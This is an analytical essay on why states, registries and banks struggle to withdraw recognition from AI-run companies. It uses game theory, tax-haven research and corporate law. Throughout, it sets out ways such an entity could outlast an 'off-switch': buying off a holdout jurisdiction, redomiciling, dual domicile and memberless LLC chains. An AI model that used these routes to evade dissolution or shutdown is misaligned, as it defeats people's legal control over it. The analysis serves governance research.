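# Coordination failures in withdrawing recognition from an AI-run entity

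## What an AI-run entity needs others to accept

A company is a legal person, which means it is separate from the people behind it and can own property, sign contracts and go to court in its own name. It can do these things because other bodies treat it as able to. A registry lists it, a bank opens an account for it, a judge hears its claims, and foreign governments let it sell to their residents. These bodies recognise the company when they treat it as having a status, so they are called its recognisers. They can also stop recognising it. Revocation is when the body that granted a status formally takes it back.

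If some recognisers withdraw and others do not, the entity may survive by relying on those that still recognise it, in which case the others have taken on the burden of withdrawing for little result. This is a coordination failure, in which a group could get what most of its members want by acting together but does not. Governments have faced such failures with shell companies, oil tankers and failing banks, and most of what is known about them comes from cases that do not involve AI. Proposals to let AI systems run companies have given this knowledge a new use.

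An AI-run entity is a company or similar legal person in which an AI system makes the decisions, whoever owns it. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes one in detail, the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp. Humans own it and must disclose that they do. An AI manager holds a cryptographic key, and anything signed with that key, such as a purchase or a lawsuit settlement, counts as the company's own act without a human having to approve each step.

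A firm whose staff use AI differs from an AI-run entity. If an accountant lets a program place orders, the orders belong to the firm, and people in the firm are responsible for them. Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, notes that the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model American statute, already gives effect to contracts made by software without making the software a legal person. A program's error binds its user much as the user's own writing error would.

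If a human director signs whatever an AI system proposes, the AI runs the company, even if the register lists a human director. An AI-run company may need such a figurehead for now, because Delaware's corporate statute requires directors to be natural persons. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), no AI has yet received legal personhood, and identifiable humans still answer for what companies do, though proposals for AI-run companies also appeared in Delaware and Argentina in 2026.

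### Searle's account of institutional power

Why should a line in a register enable an entity to hold money? The American philosopher John Searle spent decades on the general form of this question. *The Construction of Social Reality* (Searle 1995) starts from the observation that some facts hold only because people agree that they do, yet are not matters of taste. For example, a certain piece of paper is a five-dollar bill only because people agree that it is, but a person who denies that it is money is mistaken.

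Searle's formula for such facts is "X counts as Y in context C". For example, paper of a certain make (X) counts as a five-dollar bill (Y) in the United States (C). The paper has a status function, which is a function it can perform only because people collectively accept its status. A knife, by contrast, can cut regardless of what people think of it. The status carries rights, duties and permissions, which Searle calls deontic powers, and these give people reasons to act that do not depend on their desires. A bank has a duty to repay a depositor even when its managers would prefer to keep the money.

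Companies are an unusual case because they have no X. *Human Social Reality and Language*, by Searle, says that nobody turns an existing building or group of people into a corporation; the act of creation brings the corporation into being "out of nothing". The formula can also be applied repeatedly. Certain sounds count as a sentence, the sentence as a promise, the promise as a contract, and some contracts count as getting married. A company gains powers in the same way. An entry in a register counts as a company, and a company that passes a bank's checks counts as an account holder. Statuses also need to be maintained. Someone who introduces the president to Congress as the president slightly reinforces the office. By the same reasoning, every payment that a bank processes for a company helps maintain the company's standing as a customer.

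Acceptance, in the sense Searle (2015) uses in *Status functions and institutional facts*, means going along with a status, whether or not one approves of it. Searle observes that massively unjust distributions of property exist everywhere, yet people who recognise property rights still have a reason to respect them. Similarly, a bank clerk may think it reckless to let software run a company and still process its payments, because the company is on the register and the account is in order. Public opinion turning against an AI-run entity therefore does not withdraw recognition unless someone with the power to refuse recognition does so.

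Searle revised the theory in a second book, *Making the Social World* (2010), where he traced all institutional facts outside language to declarations, which are speech acts that make something so by representing it as so, such as "The meeting is adjourned." In a review of the book, Savas Tsohatzidis found a dilemma in this account. If a declaration makes something so merely by representing it as so, the community's acceptance is unnecessary. But if the fact does need that acceptance, the utterance was not a declaration in Searle's sense. Tsohatzidis suggests that a mixed account might avoid the dilemma by letting some institutional facts depend purely on declaration and others purely on acceptance, but Searle wanted a single mechanism, which rules this out.

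The mixed account looks right for companies. A company's existence under the law of the place that chartered it depends on an official act, which the registrar can undo in an afternoon, but its ability to pay a supplier depends on what a bank does. Legal existence and the ability to pay usually go together, so people seldom notice that they are separate.

Some theorists treat institutions as equilibria, patterns of behaviour from which nobody gains by departing alone. Searle rejects this view because his duty to keep a promise does not lapse when other people break theirs. He is persuasive about what an obligation is, but he grants that many people recognise their obligations and are not moved to act on them. His theory therefore cannot predict which banks will keep serving a company after other banks have stopped. Predicting these holdouts requires looking at what each party that recognises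 the company stands to gain or lose.

### Four layers of recognition

What an AI-run entity needs from others falls into four layers, with different bodies in charge of each.

| Layer | Who can withdraw it | What it gives |
|---|---|---|
| Charter | The registry of the place of registration, or an authority that can instruct it | Existence as a company, able to own and to contract |
| Money | Banks and payment firms | Holding deposits, paying and receiving payment |
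| Enforcement | Courts | Suing over debts and broken contracts, and answering such suits |
| Market access | States | Permission to do business on their territory |

Tidewell is an invented company that sells river-level forecasts to farms. An AI system runs it, and one woman owns the shares and leaves the decisions to the system. Tidewell is chartered in country A, keeps $40,000 at a bank there, and rents computing power by the month. It has customers in A and in country B, and one customer in B owes it $5,000.

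Suppose first that A's registry strikes it off and nobody else reacts. Legally this is the worst loss of the four, because under A's law there is no longer a going company to trade or to own the $40,000. But the forecasts go out the next morning, the servers run until the end of the month, and the bank keeps paying bills until somebody there looks at the register. Arbel and colleagues describe how a careful lender confirms that a company exists and is in good standing, then contacts named people to confirm who may act for it. But that lender is deciding whether to extend credit, and a bank has less occasion to check when the account is already open.

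If Tidewell loses only its bank account, it still exists, still owns its forecasting data and can still sue the customer in B, but it has nowhere to deposit the $5,000 if it wins. Its owner might pay its bills herself, or a customer might pay for its servers directly in exchange for forecasts. Without such help, an AI-run company is worse off than a human-run one of the same size, whose staff can work unpaid for a few weeks. As Arbel and colleagues stress, an AI cannot run at all without computing power.

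Losing access to the courts would harm Tidewell more slowly. It could bank and trade as before, but the customer in B could ignore its debt, and other debtors who noticed would do the same. Tidewell would then have to ask for payment in advance. If the courts also stop hearing claims against Tidewell, its suppliers will lose their protection too and will want to be paid up front.

If country B excludes Tidewell, the company loses its customers there but keeps its business in A. In *Bank of Augusta v. Earle* (1839), which Arbel and colleagues cite, the US Supreme Court accepted that a corporation created in one state may make contracts in another unless a law there prohibits it. Under that rule, Tidewell can trade in B until B acts to withdraw recognition. B can limit what Tidewell does there, but under American conflict-of-laws doctrine, the law of the place that chartered a company determines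 whether it exists.

### Dissolution as an off-switch

*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (Alexander and Simon, October 2026) is mostly about whether a state could still insist on an off-switch for a future AI that had the rights of a natural person, the status humans have from birth. Alexander and Simon set AI-run companies aside early on because they think the way companies come into being prevents the problem from arising.

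They argue that a natural person exists before the state takes any notice, so withdrawing someone's papers does not unmake the person. A corporate person comes into being only through registration, so the state that created it may also end it, along with the rights it granted. They therefore call the power to dissolve "an off-switch for the corporation, one which is already in place". Elsewhere they compare dissolution to a kill-switch, which destroys a system, whereas an off-switch only suspends it. In their view, a state needs no new doctrine in either case to get rid of an AI-run company, only an appropriate process, a condition the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel adds in a passage they quote.

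This is hard to fault as an account of the chartering state's legal power. It also fits the mixed reading of Searle, since a declaration created the company and another can dissolve it.

In support, the paper cites *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) and work by Arbel and colleagues. The two works share two authors, so they are closer to one body of work than to two independent sources. *AI Rights for Human Safety* argues for giving AIs the basic private-law rights that companies already have: to make contracts, hold property and claim compensation for harm. Arbel and colleagues write that the law can confiscate the assets of misaligned A-corps (those pursuing goals that humans do not want) and can extinguish the A-corps themselves.

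Deleting a company from the register does not itself stop the AI that runs it, but Arbel and colleagues argue that an AI without a company would face what they call strong headwinds in getting resources. In the system they propose, an AI needs an A-corp to hold the money that buys its computing power, and a seller of computing power will prefer a registered buyer because a contract with one comes with legal protection.

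That is a good argument, but it depends on the choices of sellers and banks, and its proposers do not trust them to choose correctly on their own. Some counterparties have their own reasons for wanting anonymity. Others would rather not look too closely, since checking costs money and may drive away a customer. Arbel and colleagues therefore want the law to require businesses to check an AI's credentials and to penalize those that do not. They also hope for agreements between countries, but concede that these come slowly.

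The same flexible company law alarmed the legal scholar Lynn LoPucki. *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (2026) summarizes LoPucki's argument that "algorithmic entities" would help people evade responsibility and carry on illicit business. *Law at the Speed of AI* reports LoPucki's related worry that algorithms could operate through companies beyond the effective reach of regulators. The disagreement with Alexander and Simon is narrower than it looks, because both sides could accept that a state may dissolve an entity it chartered and still differ over how much of the entity's activity would stop.

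It matters whether recognition is as easy to withdraw as it is to gain. Chesterman writes that states can grant legal personality at their discretion, and that if one state granted it to an AI system, others would probably recognise it too. A charter from one state can therefore lead to recognition in many countries. Alexander and Simon do not claim that dissolving the entity in one state would end its recognition everywhere else.

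### How many recognisers have to act

An entity is harder to cut off when its recognisers can substitute for one another. If *n* recognisers can each supply something the entity needs, and it can manage with *k* of them, then *n* − *k* + 1 must refuse before it runs short.

Access to bank accounts is difficult to cut off. If ten banks would take Tidewell as a customer and it needs only one, then *k* is 1 and all ten must refuse. If only nine refuse, Tidewell can still bank with the tenth, which may want the extra business. Sales can be easier to cut off. If Tidewell needs customers in at least six of ten countries to cover its computing bill, it fails when the fifth country shuts it out, even if the other five do nothing.

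The number of recognisers that refuse an AI-run entity does not matter when the others all depend on one that refuses. If all ten banks settle their payments through the same clearing bank, its refusal is enough, whatever the ten prefer. A recogniser in that position is a choke point. Using a choke point removes the need for everyone to agree, but it relies on one body's willingness to act and works only until someone finds a way round it.

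The same company can face a different arrangement at each layer. Charters resemble the ten banks, because one willing registry anywhere is enough to charter a replacement. Alexander and Simon's off-switch would stop a company in practice only if the chartering state were a choke point. That would require banks and foreign courts to follow the state's register promptly when it strikes a company off, and every other registry to refuse the business.

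## Why one holdout can gain when everyone else withdraws

If one willing registry is enough to keep an AI-run entity going, it matters why a registry would be willing. Consider an invented example in which ten jurisdictions host such an entity, meaning that each keeps it on its register and lets it do business there. Together they collect $100 million a year from it in fees and taxes, split equally. The entity also does harm, perhaps by helping its customers commit fraud. It can reach all ten jurisdictions from any one of them, so each suffers $15 million of harm a year as long as any of them hosts it.

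While all ten host, each collects $10 million, suffers $15 million in harm and ends up $5 million worse off than if the entity did not exist. If all ten withdrew, the entity would have nowhere to operate from and each would be at zero. Each would therefore prefer that all ten withdraw rather than all continue hosting.

Even so, no jurisdiction has a reason to withdraw first. One that withdraws alone gives up its $10 million in revenue but still suffers the $15 million in harm, so its yearly loss grows from $5 million to $15 million. The other nine then divide the same total revenue, and each further withdrawal raises the share of those that stay.

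| Hosts remaining | Net result for each host ($m) | Net result for each outsider ($m) | Cost to a host of leaving ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −5 | (none) | 10 |
| 5 | 5 | −15 | 20 |
| 2 | 35 | −15 | 50 |
| 1 | 85 | −15 | 85 |

The last host nets $85 million and will stay unless it expects a larger penalty. At the start, a penalty of $11 million would have been enough to make any one of the ten jurisdictions withdraw. They face what game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma, because each does better by hosting whatever the others do, yet all ten would be better off if none hosted.

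The nine outsiders suffer $135 million of harm between them, so they could pay the holdout $90 million a year to withdraw too and still come out ahead. But each would prefer that the other eight pay. Payment also wouldn't end the problem, because any of the ten could then readmit the entity and earn the $85 million. The outsiders would have to keep up a payment or a threat for as long as the entity was looking for a host.

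Tax havens, countries that help foreigners hide money from their home tax authorities, present a similar problem. *Fighting Multiple Tax Havens* (Elsayyad and Konrad, 2010) models a high-tax country that pays two havens to close. While both are open, they undercut each other's fees to win customers who would use either. Once one closes, the other can charge as much as the tax its customers are avoiding, so it wants far more money to close. In the simplest case, every customer would use either haven, and competition has driven both havens' profits to zero. The high-tax country can then close both for nothing by making an offer that takes effect only if both accept, but if it approaches them in turn, it must pay the second a monopolist's whole profit.

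Elsayyad and Konrad also found that closing just one haven leaves the high-tax country worse off than closing none, because its residents pay higher fees to the one that remains. Early successes are therefore a poor guide to how the campaign will end. A government that has to proceed one haven at a time should start with the haven that has the most loyal customers. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, did roughly the reverse. Its members signed tax information agreements one after another, and the recent ones were mainly with smaller havens.

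A conditional agreement, under which either all ten jurisdictions leave or none does, would help them too. None could hope to become the last host, so each would compare losing $5 million if all stay with losing nothing if all leave, and would sign without being paid. Keeping the agreement is harder, since each signatory would gain by breaking it. Elsayyad and Konrad avoid part of this difficulty by assuming a single buyer that can commit itself, and they say they set aside the problem of coordinating the countries on the buyer's side. No organization buys out hosts on behalf of everyone an AI-run entity might harm, and an eleventh jurisdiction that never signed could still offer the entity a charter.

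### When isolation makes hosting worth less

The $85 million figure is based on the assumption that the entity brings in $100 million however few hosts it has, which is often too generous. A company that only one country recognizes can reach fewer customers and banks, and may have much less to pay its host. Suppose being the only host is worth just $12 million a year. The host then loses $3 million and withdraws recognition without being threatened.

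This does not directly give the first jurisdiction a reason to leave. With ten hosts, leaving alone still turns a loss of $5 million into a loss of $15 million. But expectations about the last host can now affect what the others do. If revenue falls steadily from $100 million with ten hosts to $12 million with one, each remaining host's share stays between $10 million and $12 million, which is less than the harm it suffers. A jurisdiction should leave if it is confident the rest would follow, because its loss will then fall to zero, and stay if it expects them to stay. Either expectation can turn out to be right, so this is a different game from the prisoner's dilemma.

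The pressure needed to complete a joint withdrawal depends on whether isolating the entity raises or lowers the value of being its last recogniser. If isolation raises that value, the remaining recognisers need more pressure to withdraw as others leave. If isolation lowers it, the hard part is getting enough recognisers to leave, or to believe that others will, after which the rest should need less pressure.

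Konrad and Stolper (2016), in *Coordination and the fight against tax havens*, studied the second of these forces in a model with one haven and many small investors. An investor who hides money there pays a fee lower than the tax he avoids, but if the haven later gives up its secrecy, the penalties leave him worse off than if he had paid the tax. Sanctions and a damaged reputation hurt the haven politically, and much of this harm does not depend on how many customers it has. If a haven would clear $40 million a year with every potential customer, and the fixed harm is equivalent to $10 million, it needs a quarter of those customers to make secrecy worthwhile. Investors who expect the haven to hold out bring enough money for it to do so, but if they expect it to give in, they stay away and it gives in. The haven is certain to give in, whatever investors believe, only when the pressure costs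 it more than $40 million.

Konrad and Stolper then assume that investors are slightly unsure how much pressure the haven's politicians are willing to bear. Each level of pressure now leads to only one outcome, and above a tipping point investors stay away and the haven gives in. High fees make a haven more likely to hold out, because it has more to lose by giving in and investors know this. Lenient fines for tax evaders who come forward have the same effect, because investors then have less to fear if the haven gives in. The same reasoning should apply to people who deal with an AI-run entity. A lender who would lose little if the host withdrew recognition has little reason to leave beforehand.

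The two models are compatible, and Konrad worked on both. Konrad and Stolper note that their one-haven analysis leaves out the advantage of being the only haven left. Which force is stronger for an AI-run entity probably depends on whether outsiders accept companies chartered by the holdout. If foreign banks go on accepting any company with a valid charter, the only registry still issuing charters has something valuable to sell, but if they refuse companies from that registry, its charters are worth little outside the holdout's borders.

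### How the entity and its banks change the sums

An AI-run entity can change these payoffs by offering its host more money. The isolated host with a net loss of $3 million would stay for an extra payment of just over $3 million, and the entity should be willing to pay as long as it has that much profit left. With savings, it could pay at a loss for a few years in the hope that other hosts come back. Paying early may be cheaper. If the entity pays one jurisdiction to promise publicly that it will never withdraw, the others can no longer expect a complete withdrawal, and each loses its reason to take part.

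Isolation limits what the entity can offer a holdout because it cuts the entity's income. But a host that knows it is the only one left can demand most of the profit. This makes hosting more attractive while weakening the entity, so an outsider might see a well-paid holdout even when the entity is close to collapse.

States and banks have different things at stake in the decision. A state may want revenue, such as Delaware earns from company charters, or the trade that others have given up, which third countries sometimes take on when they deal with a sanctioned state. The incentive is strongest for small states. Konrad and Stolper observe that tax havens tend to attract large investments relative to their economies, so this business supplies a major share of their public revenue.

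For most banks, any single customer is a small part of the business. Suppose a bank earns $1 million a year from an AI-run entity and $200 million from customers who need it to make payments in dollars. A one-in-200 chance of losing the dollar business would cancel the gain from keeping the entity. The bank could therefore drop the entity without thinking it harmful or expecting to be punished for keeping it.

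The American campaign against Swiss banking secrecy shows how pressure on banks can influence a state. According to Majalla's *How to Crack Down on Tax Havens*, the US Department of Justice brought a fraud charge against the Swiss bank UBS, which handed over 4,450 names, and then pursued other Swiss banks. By January 2016 the authorities had recovered about $8 billion from the banks' clients and $1.4 billion in penalties from the banks. Konrad and Stolper add that Switzerland let its banks disclose client information after American indictments, even though bank secrecy was thought part of its national identity. A state that would have ignored a complaint about its laws had to consider the risk to its largest banks. This method works less well on a small local bank with no foreign business to lose, and an entity that needs only one account will look for a bank like that.

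### The weakest link

In *From weakest-link to best-shot*, Hirshleifer (1983) questioned the usual assumption that the amount of a public good, something everyone enjoys whoever pays for it, is the sum of what people contribute. He described a best-shot rule, under which the amount equals the largest contribution, and a weakest-link rule, under which it equals the smallest, so any one person can limit the total by contributing little.

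*Efficient Coordination in Weakest-Link Games* (Riedl, Rohde and Strobel, 2011) retells Hirshleifer's example of Anarchia, a flat island with no government. Each citizen owns a wedge of land and builds a dike along his own stretch of coast. If the sea comes over one dike, it floods the whole island, so the lowest dike sets everyone's protection. Withdrawing a charter from an AI-run entity looks much the same, because if nine of ten jurisdictions strike it off, it can still operate through the tenth.

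Unlike the citizen with the low dike, a holdout can gain from its choice. The citizen saves the cost of some earth but is flooded along with his neighbours. For this reason, theory predicts relatively little free riding, or leaving others to pay, under the weakest-link rule. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, confirmed the prediction in the laboratory and found the most free riding under the best-shot rule. But a holdout that nets $85 million does better than it would if everyone withdrew, so weakest-link theory describes its effect well but not its motives. The theory fits the motives better when lone recognition is worth $12 million, because then the holdout too would be better off if everyone withdrew.

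The best-shot rule applies when one recogniser controls a choke point. That recogniser's refusal alone is enough, so the others are tempted to leave it the burden and the blame. Market access falls between the best-shot and weakest-link rules, because each country that excludes the entity does some damage even if others hold out. Arce and Sandler (2001), in *Transnational public goods*, find that "weaker-link" goods, in which the smallest contribution counts most but the others still count, are common in dealings between states.

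### What happened when people played the game

Even if everyone would be better off withdrawing together, they might not manage it. The best-known evidence comes from experiments with students, reported in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990). *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results* (Crawford, 1991) describes the design in detail. In each round, every member of a group picked a whole number from 1 to 7, called effort, without talking to the others. Each player earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest number in the group, minus 10 cents times their own number.

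Each player earned $1.30 if everyone picked 7 and 70 cents if everyone picked 1. A player who picked 7 earned only 10 cents if anyone else picked 1. High effort is like early withdrawal in that it requires a sacrifice, which is wasted if even one other party fails to match it.

In groups of 14 to 16, players' first choices varied widely, but choices then fell quickly, and by the tenth round 72% of players were choosing 1. When the experimenters removed the cost of effort, 84% chose 7 at once and 96% had reached it by the fifth round. When they restored the cost, 84% were choosing 1 within five rounds. The players evidently understood where their interests lay, but even their recent success did not keep them at 7. Pairs did much better. Among players who kept the same partner, 90% reached 7 within seven rounds, while choices in pairs that changed every round showed no clear trend.

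The size of the group matters because one doubtful member is enough to spoil the result. If each of the others is 95% likely to choose 7, a player with one partner can be 95% confident of a good result, but a player with fifteen partners choosing independently can be only about 46% confident. The ten jurisdictions face similar arithmetic when being the only one to recognize the entity is worth $12 million. If all ten must decide simultaneously, a jurisdiction should withdraw only if it is nearly 80% sure that the other nine will, which requires each of the nine to be about 97% likely to withdraw.

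Other researchers have reproduced the collapse many times, with groups as small as six. Yet Devetag and Ortmann (2006), in *When and Why?*, concluded from a survey of the experiments that such failures are probably the exception, both inside and outside the laboratory. They list many changes that help, and found that players do better when effort costs little, when the safe choice pays less, when they can talk beforehand, and when a successful group takes in newcomers slowly and tells them its history. Governments can copy several of these by compensating a registry for lost fees, announcing their intentions, or beginning with a few countries that trust one another and adding more.

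Devetag and Ortmann's optimism does not apply to every holdout, though. In the experiments they survey, all the players earn most when everyone cooperates fully. A player who picks 1 while the rest pick 7 gets 70 cents, when he could have had $1.30 by also picking 7. The host that nets $85 million gains by holding out, so talking beforehand would do little to change its mind.

Riedl and colleagues tested a stronger remedy. Two players interacted only if both agreed, so players could exclude one another. Losing partners reduced a player's earnings. Over thirty rounds, groups of eight averaged an effort of 6.85 when they could exclude players and 4.00 when they could not. In nine of the ten groups that could exclude players, everyone chose an effort of 7 within the first ten rounds. Groups of 24 also succeeded.

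Players excluded their lowest-effort contacts 38.5% of the time, and about 72% of those excluded then raised their effort. In slightly more than half of the cases, excluding someone lowered the excluder's own earnings in the short run. The published version, *Efficient coordination in weakest link games* (2016), reports that choosing partners helps even when exclusion doesn't materially affect the person excluded.

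States that have withdrawn could treat a holdout the same way by refusing to deal with its banks or its other companies. I expect this to work on a holdout that gets more from them than the entity pays it. But unlike the excluded students, who had no outside income, a host can fall back on the entity's fees.

### How an expected withdrawal can cause one

The economists Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig built the standard model of bank runs in 1983, and Konrad and Stolper cite it as a prominent case of choices that reinforce one another. A bank takes deposits that customers may withdraw at any time and lends the money for years. Imagine 100 depositors with $1,000 each, at a bank whose loans will repay everyone in full if it waits but would sell for only $70,000 today. The bank can pay a few depositors early without putting the others at risk, but if all 100 withdraw at once, the first 70 get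 everything and the last 30 get nothing. A depositor who expects a run should therefore join it, even if he knows that the loans are sound. Deposit insurance stops the run because depositors no longer need to withdraw early to be repaid.

Something similar could happen to Tidewell, the invented forecasting company. A farmer who has paid for a year of forecasts will ask for a refund now if he expects Tidewell's bank to close its account, whatever he thinks about software running companies. The computing supplier will want payment in advance for the same reason, and the bank may see the money draining out and close an account it had meant to keep. An announcement that several large recognisers will withdraw in six months could therefore have much of its effect before any of them acts. Konrad and Stolper report that investors often moved money out of Switzerland just before new measures against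 secrecy took effect or received final approval. A host that wanted to keep the entity could try guaranteeing its customers against loss, much as deposit insurance protects bank depositors.

The comparison with a bank run suits creditors and customers better than registries. A depositor who arrives early takes cash that later ones would have received, so nobody wants to be last. A registry that strikes the entity off takes nothing from the other registries, and may leave them with more business. Tidewell's customers could therefore be leaving while a registry was still competing to keep it. A run also depends on what people expect, so a false rumour could bring down a harmless AI-run company as quickly as a justified warning could a dangerous one.

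## Companies that move their registration offshore

Almost everywhere, the law lets a company register in one place and do business in another. A company chartered in the Cayman Islands can sell to customers in Texas and rent servers in Ireland without becoming a Texan or an Irish company. An AI-run entity that loses its charter can turn to another registry only because of these rules, which are much older than AI. In *Algorithmic Entities*, LoPucki (2018) works out what they would mean for a company that no human controls.

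### The law that travels with a company

The main rule, which American courts call the internal affairs doctrine, is that the law of the place that chartered a company governs dealings among its shareholders, directors and officers, wherever the company trades. Without such a rule, a company could face conflicting demands. For example, if one state let shareholders choose the whole board and another gave workers half the seats, a company trading in both states could not comply with both laws.

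LoPucki argues that the internal affairs rule covers far more than internal affairs. The chartering state's law also determines who may form a company, what they must disclose about its owners, and how much humans must take part in running it. A company with no human shareholders or managers has few internal disputes, but it can exist only if the law on these other points allows it.

The limits of the doctrine are unsettled. Ann Lipton's *New Challenges to the Internal Affairs Doctrine*, published by Oxford Law Blogs, describes a Californian law that required public companies headquartered in California to have a minimum number of women on their boards, wherever they were chartered. At least one lawsuit challenged it on internal affairs grounds. Lipton traces the uncertainty to two incompatible justifications for the doctrine. One treats a company as a creation of its chartering state, so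 no other state can alter how it is governed. The other treats it as a contract between investors and managers, so a state with a much stronger interest in the matter should be able to override the terms, as it can with other contracts. On the contract view, a state whose residents were being harmed by an AI-run company could argue for applying its own rules on who may run one.

### Who can dissolve a company

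No state can dissolve another state's company. LoPucki cites two American decisions for this. In *In re Blixseth* (2012), a federal bankruptcy appeals panel held that only the courts of the state of incorporation can dissolve a corporation. West Virginia's highest court had quoted a legal encyclopedia for the same rule in *Young v. JCR Petroleum* (1992). Both decisions concern American states, but a court has no more control over a foreign country's register than over a neighbouring state's. The power that Alexander and Simon call an off-switch therefore belongs only to the jurisdiction where the founders choose to register the company.

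Even there, winding up a dissolved company's affairs can take years. Bayern (2019) points out in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* that under the Model Business Corporation Act, a template for many state laws, a dissolved corporation can still collect and sell its assets, sue, and be sued. New York's highest court wrote in 1935 that a "change of status is invisible to the world," so outsiders may not notice that a company has been dissolved.

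Other states can seize any assets the company has on their territory and attach conditions to its permission to do business there. A Missouri court held in 1983 that these conditions may be harsher than those for local companies, although American states may not use them to obstruct trade with one another. Country B could therefore shut Tidewell, the invented forecasting company, out of its market, and might also seize the $5,000 that Tidewell's customer there owes.

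Governments rarely use these powers against companies merely because they are foreign. American states ask foreign companies to identify themselves, name a local agent for legal papers and pay a fee, but many do not comply. The main penalty, according to Bayern's *The Implications of Modern Business–Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (2016), is that the company cannot sue in the state's courts until it registers.

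A few places go further. California, Japan and India apply some of their own company law to foreign-chartered companies with strong enough local ties, and New York and Switzerland apply their own rules on managers' liability. LoPucki doubts that these rules would constrain a company run by software. California could insist on its own procedure for electing directors, but the directors would be nominees, people who lend their names and follow instructions. If the company were chartered in Delaware, Delaware law would still determine what it had to disclose about its owners. He is probably right about governance rules, but losing assets or customers would harm an AI-run company as much as any other. However, an online business may have little in any one country to seize.

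### A company with no members

Most companies, however automated, have an owner whom a state can find and fine, question or persuade. Bayern, an American law professor, has described a way to remove the owner as well, using the limited liability company (LLC), an American form of company with few fixed rules. An LLC's owners are called members, and a private contract called the operating agreement sets out how it is run.

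A founder creates an LLC and becomes its only member. She has it adopt an operating agreement under which it acts as a software system decides. She then transfers to the LLC the machines the system runs on and any intellectual property it needs, and resigns. The LLC now has no members, and its operating agreement gives legal effect to the software's decisions. It can own property, make contracts and go to court.

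Her resignation is the contested step because more than twenty states base their statutes on a model law under which an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members. Bayern argues in *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law* that this is only a default, which the operating agreement can change or remove. New York's statute allows 180 days or another period set by the agreement.

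The lawyer Matthew Scherer has objected that courts would not allow it. Some statutes define an LLC as an organization of one or more persons, and Scherer thinks judges would rule that an LLC stops being one when it loses its last member. Bayern replies that several states already let an LLC exist before it has any members. He also asks who would bring the case. If a robot's LLC buys a house for $350,000, and the neighbours find out eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000, it is hard to say what wrong the neighbours have suffered, or whether the seller should get back the house and keep the money.

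Scherer may be right about what judges would do, but that matters much less than it seems, because Bayern offers alternatives that don't require an LLC with no members. A founder could create two LLCs, make each the sole member of the other, and then resign from both. Or she could recruit 1,000 scattered members, require 990 of them to agree to any change, and pay 20 to vote no.

Other countries are stricter. Bayern, Burri and colleagues, in *Company Law and Autonomous Systems*, report that most German scholars think a company can be without members only for a transitional period before it dissolves. LoPucki found that none of eight foreign jurisdictions allowed memberless companies. But in all eight the member could itself be a company, so a memberless American LLC might own a foreign company.

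A registry might not notice that a company has no directors. LoPucki filed a Delaware tax report for 2016 on behalf of BA 230 Corporation, which had none. The online form let him leave out a director's name, although the statute requires one. In August 2017, the state's website still showed the company in good standing.

### Four ways to change registration

An AI-run entity can leave a jurisdiction even if it has owners. Suppose country A announces that it will strike Tidewell off its register in a month, and Tidewell wants a charter from country C instead. LoPucki describes four ways a company can do this without moving its assets or operations.

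The simplest method is an asset sale. Tidewell forms a new company in C, transfers everything it owns to that company, and dissolves. The new company is a successor entity, a separate legal person that takes over the business. Few jurisdictions prohibit such a sale, and it may not appear in any public record. However, it may trigger taxes, and some contracts and licences are hard to transfer.

Tidewell could also merge into the new company, if the laws of A and C both allow it. Or it could convert, or redomicile, by filing papers to become a company of C without ending its existence. Delaware treats a company that converts this way as the same entity as before and does not require it to wind up its affairs.

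The fourth method, dual domicile, is best arranged before trouble starts. Delaware and Nevada let a non-American company register there while it still exists under its home country's law. Delaware law lets the company give up either registration later. If Tidewell had set up dual domicile in Delaware when it was founded, it would already have been a Delaware company on the day A made its announcement.

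These methods differ in how many recognisers must accept the company again. After an asset sale, the company in C must pass the checks that Tidewell's bank runs on new customers. After a conversion, the same company holds the same account, and the bank may see only a change of details. States that want banks to follow a revocation should therefore require companies to report a conversion to their banks.

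LoPucki checked how widely these methods were available by surveying the law of his eight foreign jurisdictions, including Ras Al Khaimah, a free trade zone in the United Arab Emirates. None of the eight offered dual domicile. The table shows his results for the other three methods.

| Jurisdiction | Asset sale | Merger | Conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cayman Islands | In and out | In and out | In and out |
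| Ras Al Khaimah | In and out | Neither | Neither |
| United Kingdom | In and out | In and out, European and treaty countries only | In only, from European and treaty countries |
| Germany | In and out | In and out, European and treaty countries only | In and out, European and treaty countries only |
| India | In and out | In and out, in two steps | In and out, in two steps |
| Switzerland | In and out | In and out | Out only |
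| China | Neither | Neither | Neither |
| Japan | Neither | Neither | Neither |

Six of the eight jurisdictions allowed companies both to enter and to leave by at least one method, while Japan and China allowed neither. Only the Cayman Islands fully allowed all three methods in both directions. LoPucki concludes that most jurisdictions in the world probably allow both entry and exit. Eight jurisdictions are weak support for that conclusion, especially since he chose them for variety and describes three as corporate havens. He also inferred the result for Ras Al Khaimah from its regulations not forbidding asset sales.

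But an entity needs only one route. LoPucki adds that even Japan and China could not fully contain a business. Its controller could form a company there, put assets into it, and later sell the assets and send the proceeds abroad. The business would then have moved without any company changing its registration.

### Whether competition for charters defeats regulation

LoPucki thinks that competition for charters, combined with the ease of moving, makes it virtually impossible for any one government to regulate companies controlled by algorithms. Governments together collect billions of dollars a year from selling charters. Many buyers want as few restrictions as possible, so a government that adds one loses business to a government that doesn't. If a legislature banned algorithmic control of companies anyway, founders would buy their charters elsewhere, so the ban would not work until nearly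 every jurisdiction had adopted it.

Registries face the same problem here as the ten hosts discussed earlier. It would get worse if a jurisdiction began to sell charters designed for AI-run companies, as lawmakers in Delaware and Argentina proposed in 2026.

Bayern is much less alarmed. He writes that legislatures could repeal the statutes he relies on, and that a memberless LLC remains subject to ordinary law, so a state can regulate it and people can sue it. But he stresses that his method needs only one state to permit it, because the others would recognize the result. If so, repeal in one state achieves little while another keeps its statute. The two scholars largely agree on how the system works but disagree about how much harm would result, and Bayern leaves the overall benefits and dangers for another occasion.

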